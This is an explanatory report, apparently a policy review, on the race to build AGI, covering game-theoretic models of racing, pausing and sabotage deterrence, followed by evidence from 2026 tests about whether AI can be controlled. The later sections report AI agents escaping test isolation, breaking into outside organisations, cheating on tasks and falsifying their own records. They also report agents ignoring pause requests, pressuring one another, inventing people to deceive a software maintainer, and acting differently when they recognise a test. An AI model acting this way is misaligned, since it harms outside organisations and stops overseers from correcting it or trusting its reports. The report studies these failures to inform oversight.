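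1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

where *lead* is its score minus its rival's, e is the mathematical constant, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the state ahead wins about 60 percent of the time if *m* is 2 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In a less decisive race, a small lead is not worth a large risk, and states that discover they are far behind compete less.

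Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. In the missile race, the real gap was large but secret. American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases were picked to fit the model, so they don't test it, but they show that a government can race against a rival that is making little progress.

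Inspections under an AI treaty would let each side see how advanced the other was. If AGI seemed likely to give its developer decisive power and the two sides were close in capability, inspections without limits on development could intensify the race. Inspections would be less risky if both sides had to stop at an agreed level, because neither could then use the information to decide how much safety to give up.

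In both models, the teams know exactly how much danger their choices create, but a government that doesn't know whether AGI can be controlled can't know this. Such a government might take less risk if it learned more about the danger, even though information about a rival's capability can lead it to take more.

### Laggards, and the effect of safer technology

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models when states will deploy a risky technology before they have learned to use it safely. In the model, a state that is far behind the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, does not use the technology unless it catches up. A more hostile state that is only slightly behind will cut corners on safety to win, so the shared danger can fall if that state catches up.

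*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to this account of laggards. In the experiment, people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Laboratory volunteers are a poor substitute for governments, but their behaviour did match the pattern in the models.

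If this is right, export controls might put a rival so far behind that it gives up, or leave it close enough to gamble.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes risk compensation, in which people take more risks because something has become safer. Suppose research lowers *p* from 20 to 5 percent and *q* from 25 to 8 percent in the worked example. Before the research, both states could trust each other and hold, with no chance of catastrophe. Afterwards both race, and the chance is 8 percent. If further research cut *q* to 1 percent, they would still race, but the chance of catastrophe would fall to 1 percent. In this example, the danger is greatest at the middle stage, when AGI looks safe enough to race for but the risk is still substantial.

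False reassurance would be worse. If a developer convinced both governments that the odds of catastrophe were 5 and 8 percent when they were really 20 and 25 percent, both would race and face the 25 percent risk.

### Models that allow states to cooperate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both are likely to hurry. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still hurry, but an agreement not to hurry is more stable.

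Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will build AGI and that both perceive the same risks. Their basic model therefore compares a slow route to AGI with a fast one and cannot show whether a halt would last. It also leaves out the disagreement about risk that draws the pessimist into the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another model to include existential risks that build up over time, which could create conditions for cooperation.

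Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a moratorium on ASI directly. A frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad they think loss of control would be. There are four kinds of outcome:

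- Safe Harmony: both fear catastrophe so much that they pause.
- Trust: both would rather pause together but might race out of mistrust.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- Preemption: both race, most often when they are nearly level.

Subversion hurts a country that plans to stop first and invite others to follow, because its restraint gives the lagging country a better chance of winning. A mutual pause is easier when the winner's prize is smaller or when countries are moderately uncertain whether ASI is possible.

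Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may be moving towards a pause because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence includes polling in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such polls don't measure how American or Chinese leaders would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

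### The case for racing to keep a lead

People who want their country to race usually start from the claim that somebody will build AGI anyway. The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes their argument, which it summarises as the belief that if we don't build AGI, they will, and that it would be worse if they had it. "They" may be another company but most often means China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

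*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes a race but provides a numerical case for one. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and its leaders think they have a 90 percent chance of controlling it. They also think that if they stop, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. If they regard those two outcomes as equally bad, they will build ASI, because the risk of disaster is 10 percent if they build it and 20 percent if they stop. They will do so even though humanity as a whole might much prefer Chinese dominance to extinction.

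On the same figures, an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese ASI from 20 percent to 5 percent would make stopping the safer choice for the United States. The calculation leaves out the chance that China would attack the American project before it was finished.

A more optimistic argument holds that the leader can use its lead to make AI safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a large enough lead takes every precaution, which supports this argument up to a point. Advocates of racing can add that a country that stops alone loses the chance to use its lead this way. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

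However, the lead has to last long enough to be useful. A rival could steal the model's weights and catch up with little effort, or overtake the leader during a pause. Building the lead may also use up the time it was supposed to provide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that faster progress gives researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability. If a step that would have taken 12 months takes four, they have a third of the time to learn from the systems they already have. Competition also encourages developers to move people and AI systems from safety research to improving capabilities.

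Fear of losing can make very large risks seem acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, much as some Cold War politicians preferred nuclear war to communist rule. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. If two rival governments each took an independent ten percent risk of catastrophe with AGI, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 percent.

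### Katzke and Futerman's argument against a race

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing to ASI and argue that, if those assumptions hold, a race is self-defeating. They don't try to prove that ASI is coming or that anyone will lose control of it.

The main assumption is that the first state with ASI gains a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, ASI must improve military power too suddenly for rivals to keep up or interfere, and it must weaken their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A further assumption is that governments are rational, understand what ASI could do and put their own survival first. Without it, they would have no reason to race.

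Three dangers follow:

- War. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack a rival's data centres first. A state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand ASI, did not know about the project or believed they could win. Rivals that did not understand ASI would not be racing, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. Rivals that believed they could win would keep the race close, leaving no time for caution.
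- Loss of control. An AI that could defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its own makers if it escaped. The sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would also leave them little time to develop ways to control it.
- Concentration of power. The few people in charge of an obedient ASI would have overwhelming power inside their own country. A democracy could win the race and cease to be one.

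Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. A state should then cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one in nine. They therefore think verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect. They also doubt that a treaty would need strong enforcement, because no rational state would want to break it while others complied.

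That conclusion depends on how bad it would be to race alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, too, mutual restraint is better for both states than a race, so the dangers of a race do not by themselves show which game the states are playing. In the worked example, a state that thinks *p* is five percent gains by racing against a state that holds. Katzke and Futerman's argument works only if leaders think that winning alone would be worse than not racing at all.

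Some leaders might not accept this argument. Those who expect to control an ASI may not see their own power at home as a drawback, and an authoritarian government would not regret the loss of liberal democracy, though it might fear a coup. The argument is most persuasive to leaders who take loss of control seriously, but the optimists it persuades least are the most likely to start a race.

Critics can also reject the assumption that AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage. If AI shifted power gradually, a rival would have less reason to attack, but the winner would also gain less. A leader could then want AGI for economic growth or a modest military advantage, and racing for those rewards would not lead to all the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe.

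### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical of voluntary restraint. They argue that armies want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that each side would keep developing them for fear that the other was doing so in secret. The claim about armies describes a prisoner's dilemma, but fear of secret work could also prevent cooperation in an assurance game. In either case, they think treaties will fail without a threat of force.

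Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It works in the following steps:

1. One state starts a project that could give it unchallengeable power.
2. Its rivals have reason to fear both success and failure. If the state controls the AI, it can dominate them. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
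3. The rivals can interfere before the AI is finished, first by secretly disrupting its training and, if necessary, by destroying data centres.
4. The state expects this and does not attempt the project, and its rivals hold back for the same reason.

MAIM's great attraction is that it does not require governments to agree on whether AGI is controllable. A state that believes AGI is perfectly controllable still has reason to stop a rival from getting it, and can itself be deterred by the threat of sabotage. In the worked example, an optimist that puts *p* at five percent expects to gain 4.5 by racing alone. If sabotage would stop its project 80 percent of the time and leave it with a loss of 2, the expected gain falls to −0.7, and it should hold back. If sabotage worked only half the time, racing would still have an expected gain of 1.25.

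Nuclear deterrence works differently because it relies on retaliation after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

Here *I* is the cost of the strike, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth about 12 to justify a strike when *π* is 90 percent, and 910 when *π* is 10 percent. A secure ability to retaliate therefore makes a first strike very unattractive.

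The paper argues that no such protection exists in an AGI race, because a state with an obedient AGI would dominate its rivals too completely for them to retaliate. MAIM partly answers this objection by having rivals threaten to attack before the AGI is complete. But this requires them to attack a country that has not attacked them, at the right moment and on incomplete evidence.

### Whether rivals could find and disable a project

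Hendrycks and colleagues think a large AI project would be easy to see and fairly easy to sabotage. They describe an American compound in the desert that satellites could observe and an enemy could strike. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements to reveal a project.

A rival would have to find the data centre and also know what its computers were doing and how close the project was to success, because the same building can train a medical model or an ASI. Verifying a treaty would also require detecting hidden projects, but under MAIM rivals would have to detect them sooner, because an attack that comes too late is useless.

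Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that projects would become harder to observe if developers could spread training across many sites or build ASI with less computing power. Both changes would also make sabotage harder. Extreme security, by contrast, involves gathering everything in one place, which makes a project more vulnerable to a single attack.

Sabotage may also delay a project less than expected. Destroying a data centre doesn't erase copies of the model stored elsewhere or what the researchers have learned, and the target can fix the weakness that the saboteurs used. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities but did not end the programme. If each attack delayed an AI project by six months, a two-year delay would take four attacks. If each attack had a five percent chance of leading to war, the chance of war across all four would be about 19 percent.

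Sabotage may also become harder over time, because security that protects a model from theft also hinders saboteurs. Barnett and Scher noted this tension in their Threat of Sabotage scenario. If milder sabotage stopped working and only missile strikes were left, MAIM would become less stable, because every attack would carry a greater risk of war.

Defenders can reply that deterrence doesn't need certain success, as the 80 percent example shows. That is true if the chance of success stays high and both sides know it. Both conditions are hard to meet when the methods of sabotage are secret, because a government that reveals how it would disable a data centre helps the target prevent it.

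### What would trigger an attack

A deterrent works best when both sides know what is forbidden. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten "destabilizing" AI projects and to say in advance how they would escalate from minor sabotage to physical attack. An obvious thing to forbid is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They believe anyone who started one at full speed would probably lose control.

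However, researchers may hand over their work gradually, with AI writing code, then choosing experiments, then supervising other AI systems. Satellite images would show the same building and the same electricity use throughout. If the rule covered only full automation, a state could automate almost all of its research and claim that a few people were still in charge. A rule that covered any AI help with research might forbid what every leading company does.

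False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose two percent of large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and an intelligence agency correctly identifies 90 percent of them but wrongly raises the alarm about five percent of the others. Only about 27 percent of its alarms would be correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack an ordinary project, but if it waited for certainty, it might miss a real bid for dominance.

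Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency about data centres, which would reduce such mistakes. But it might also intensify competition, if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that states compete hardest when they know they are close in a decisive race. Openness about what a data centre is used for would help MAIM more than openness about how good the resulting model is, though inspectors might find it hard to show one without the other.

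### Whether sabotage would stay limited

The rival of a state that is racing alone has to compare the danger of doing nothing with the danger of war. Let *d* be the chance that its attack stops the project and *w* the chance that the attack leads to a war costing 100. Using the payoffs in the worked example, an attack is worthwhile if

*d* × (10 + 90*p*) > 100*w*

If *d* is 80 percent and the rival thinks *p* is five percent, it should attack only if the chance of war is below about 12 percent. If it thinks *p* is 20 percent, that limit rises to about 22 percent. When a state fears loss of control, its threat to attack is more believable, but it also accepts a greater risk of war.

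History gives some reason to doubt the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government that thought an AI project might fail, or might produce something less powerful than its makers promised, could also decide to wait. But Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict.

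They also explain that an attacker might expect to avoid a larger war because cyberattacks or conventional strikes could seem too limited to provoke nuclear retaliation, which makes such attacks more tempting. The target might see them differently, especially if it believed it had permanently lost an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals' willingness to attack encourages restraint, whereas Katzke and Futerman consider it one of the main reasons to fear a race. Both could be right if states usually hold back but one eventually miscalculates, with terrible results.

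Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. This would make a strike less likely to escalate but could also make it easier to order. They argue that AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage and that planning would make the situation safer. This is a reasonable argument for crisis hotlines and clear warnings, whether or not the threat of sabotage deters anyone.

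MAIM also has no natural end. Governments bound by a treaty could agree to allow ASI once scientists had shown that people could control it, but under MAIM the same proof might make a rival more eager to attack, because the owner of a controllable ASI could use it to dominate everyone else.

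## What tests and incidents show about whether AI can be controlled

Models of an AGI race depend heavily on the probability that an AGI escapes control, which must be assumed. The only direct evidence comes from weaker systems, through tests and incidents in which AI did things its operators had not intended. By the end of 2026, there was much more of this evidence. In tests that came to light that summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of at least four outside organisations.

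### What a safety case has to show

A government that wanted to know whether an AGI was controllable would probably ask its developer for a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and tie each one to a particular context of use. An argument that a model is safe in a chat window does not show that it is safe inside a power company's network. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. This matters for AGI because it might escape during training or testing.

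A developer can argue that its AI is too weak to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. The first argument is unlikely to work for AGI, but the other two can be combined. If an AI attempted something dangerous in one task in 1,000, and safeguards missed one attempt in 100, an attempt would get through about once in 100,000 tasks. If copies of the AI carried out a million tasks a day, that would be about ten times a day. It would happen more often if the AI could tell when the safeguards were weak and waited until then to act.

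Testers need many tests to support failure rates this low. If they see no failures in *n* independent tests, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. The result applies only to the model they tested, under conditions similar to those in the tests.

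### Why a good record may not carry over to the next model

Governments would have to decide about AGI before anyone had used it, so much of their evidence would come from weaker models. A weaker model may behave well only because it lacks the opportunity to misbehave. If it can't find security flaws, for instance, nobody learns whether it would exploit them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company's existing tests had not captured them. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design better tests, and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it works only if the first failure is small enough to learn from.

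Newer models are not always better behaved. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model keeps to what people want. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, the model had two main problems. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even if that might be unsafe.

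The cancellation shows that tests can catch a bad model and that a company will sometimes act on the result. But OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base, and a pass is weaker evidence that a model is controllable if the developer keeps retraining and retesting until one passes. If each uncontrollable model has an independent ten percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is about 41 percent.

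### Models that recognise tests

Test recognition weakens the evidence further. Let *a* be the share of tests that an uncontrollable system recognises, and suppose it behaves well in all of those. If it fails a share *f* of the others, its chance of passing a test is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*)

Suppose again that an official starts out 50 percent confident that a system is controllable, and that a controllable system would pass 95 percent of the time. If *f* is 90 percent, a pass quickly becomes weaker evidence that the system is controllable as recognition rises.

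| Share of tests the uncontrollable system recognises | Chance that it passes | Official's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 63% |
| 90% | 91% | 51% |

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

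Such studies count a model as recognizing a test only when it says so, so the true rate could be higher. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now suggests that developers track test recognition and set thresholds at which they would block further work. A threshold would be useful as long as developers did not stay below it by training models to stop mentioning tests, since those models might still recognize tests without revealing it.

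### The breach of Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another by 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

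The trouble began mostly with agents whose tasks had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents had already cheated to get the answers. They wrongly believed that an automatic grader would also check how they got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The attack did not improve their scores.

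The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR's findings don't suggest that they wanted power or freedom. Some carried on after noting in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. This is less alarming than a system that secretly plans to overthrow its makers, but it is still evidence against controllability, because an operator can't reliably direct an AI that can't be relied on to stay within its task, whatever its motive.

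The agents' cooperation also makes safety cases harder to build. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to get information for the group, and together the agents reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone. A developer that tested one agent at a time would have missed this. OpenAI observed that agents also adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

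The agents got in the way of one another's work and ignored requests to pause, so the group was far from a single competent adversary. Because OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full abilities, the breach does not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

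Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it did not stop. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
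- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Mythos 5 did real damage because it thought nothing around it was real. The usual worry about test recognition is that an AI will behave well because it knows it is being tested, but this incident shows another danger. An AI that behaves differently in tests is dangerous whenever it misjudges whether it is in one, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

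Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since its models had false information and did not need to break out of anything. It saw no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. That is a fair account of the cause, but the distinction matters less to a government, because AGI operators will also make configuration mistakes and the system has to remain under control when they do.

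The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had a similar experience with its own tests in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents could use the internet and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

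In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

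Nobody had told the agent whether or not to deceive people. Mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the task, but others broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

Anthropic found breaches in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI also counted failed attempts and its agents had permission to use the internet. A developer still could not safely use a failure rate from one set of tests in a safety case for another setting.

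### How long people took to notice

In all three cases, people were able to end the tests once they understood what was happening, but understanding it often took a long time.

| Tests | Agents' internet access | Earliest known activity | When the operator understood | What alerted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents found a way around | May | 19–20 July | A security alert |
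| Anthropic | Open by mistake | April | 23–24 July | A review of old records |
| AISI | Open on purpose | 25 July | 28 July | Unusual data traffic |

OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent exchanging messages and found instances of forbidden internet access. After an outage in early July, security staff closed some of the routes and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response did not realize how significant the messages were. By the time an alert led to a full investigation on 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters.

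An off switch helps only if an AI's operators notice a problem before the AI does irreversible damage. Today's agents appear to need a long time to do such damage, if they could do it at all. A more capable system would probably need less time, and one that hid its activity would take longer to detect.

The agents in the OpenAI incident tried to hide some of what they were doing. They researched how to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about seven percent of the records it evaluated. The full set of records was so large that METR's three investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

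### Evidence that control may be improving

Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model was the only one that stopped by itself. It concedes that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. GPT-6.1 Astra, which got worse in similar respects, is evidence against that optimism. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. This gives governments some reassurance about products already on sale, but less about AGI, because developers usually test a new model's full abilities before they add those safeguards.

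The incidents yielded detailed evidence about their causes. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI could search this writing for signs of trouble. It found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during training, which may have reinforced the habits that later led to the breach. Developers can try to remove causes they find, but they might have learned much less from a model that reasoned silently.

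That advantage may not last. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If later systems leave fewer readable traces, a drop in reported incidents could mean that control has improved or that detection has got worse.

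OpenAI has also strengthened its defences. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models without live internet access and using teams of the company's strongest models to look continually for ways out, so that staff can close them. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. But on 20 September, two months after the breach came to light, a mistake in network settings gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

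These measures are meant for a model that might misbehave, and OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It also says that the Hugging Face breach showed the danger of relying on isolation alone. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that, under current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Several imperfect barriers are better than one, provided that the same event does not defeat them all, but an agent that escapes isolation and falsifies its records weakens two at once.

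### Safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

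The guidelines call for better alignment training, stronger isolation, live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and records that agents cannot alter. The last of these is a direct response to what happened in July. The automatic graders that reward a model would not see its reasoning, to avoid teaching it to write reassuring thoughts. The guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

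By November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its own process. A government would be right to welcome this. A safety case that a company writes and approves itself may persuade the company's board, but a cautious outside decision-maker would be right to want someone else to check it.

METR's investigation shows both the value and the limits of outside checks. OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand unredacted records and widened their access when they pointed out gaps. But OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

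METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for a thorough inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It would also like experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These could help establish why a model misbehaved, which a developer needs to know before it can argue that its next model won't misbehave in the same way.

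### Whether anyone could control a far superior intelligence

Better tests and safety cases will not help if controlling AI is impossible. Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't reliably control a vastly superior intelligence, and his argument starts from the limits of human understanding. A person would have to be as intelligent as such a system to predict exactly what it would do. An explanation simple enough for people to follow would leave out much of what determined its decisions. Proofs of safety, and the programs that check them, might also contain errors.

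Critics can reply that control doesn't always require prediction. A weak chess player can't foresee a chess program's moves but can know that every move will be legal. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way. It doesn't prevent engineers from proving things about a program they designed to make such proofs possible.

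*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds on this possibility. Its approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. The proof is only as reliable as the model of the world. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but in July they were not, so a proof that assumed isolation would have given no protection.

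*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead of agents. This system would explain observations and answer questions, with an estimate of its own uncertainty, but would not pursue goals in the world. It could also judge whether an agent's proposed action was too dangerous. However, someone could turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that acted on its answers, and companies that profit from agents would have a reason to try.

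In November 2026 OpenAI accepted part of the worry behind Yampolskiy's argument. It said that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding, and it proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, unlike a permanent ban.

Yampolskiy's argument is weaker for an AGI that only matches human experts, since managers already supervise specialists who know more than they do. But an AGI could run as thousands of fast copies that share what they learn, and supervising all of them at once may be closer to the problem he describes.

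## What governments and companies have done since 2025

During 2026, AI agents escaped their operators' control for days at a time. The reactions of governments and companies are better evidence than a workshop or a game of what they would do about AGI, because they had real money and power at stake. But the evidence is still indirect, since nobody has yet had to give up an AGI that seemed within reach.

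Barnett and Scher described four possible responses: leave companies in charge, race through a national project, threaten to sabotage rivals, or halt. The American government has stayed closest to the first, while using export controls to hold China back. No government has ordered a halt.

Leaders have also said much more about keeping AI under human control than they have written into law. Statements are easy to make and abandon, so they are weaker evidence than binding acts.

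| Measure | Legal force | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Act | Binding, with fines | Makes developers assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful models |
| American chip controls | Binding | Limit China's access to advanced chips |
| American defence authorisation act for 2026 | Binding on the Pentagon | Requires planning for AGI |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Commits six companies to controls and audits |
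| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed by both governments, with no published rules | Lets them discuss risks and warn each other |
| Understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI | Spoken | Keeps people involved in major military decisions |
| OpenAI's 11-day halt | The company's own decision | Stopped training and testing of its most capable models |

### A duty to plan for AGI

The National Defense Authorization Act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025, mentions AGI by name. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading and what America's adversaries are doing. It must also propose how the armed forces should evaluate, adopt and govern such systems and reduce their risks. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January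 2027.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota called this sort of preparation a "no regrets" policy, since it would be useful whether AGI arrives in two years or 20. But the committee belongs to the Pentagon, whose main concerns are using AI and countering an adversary's. The committee can recommend what to do about a private company close to building an AGI that isn't known to be controllable, but the act doesn't give it the power to stop the company.

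### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the accord followed suggestions from technology executives that companies should slow frontier development or risk losing control. The accord itself sets no pace. It commits each company to four layers of checks:

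1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and afterwards, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from everyone else.

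The first layer reflects the summer's incidents. The third could help governments with a problem they have had throughout: companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems. However, the auditor checks whether the controls operate as the company intended, so a company with excellent controls for a chatbot could pass its audit even if nobody knew whether those controls would hold an AGI. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose a lenient one.

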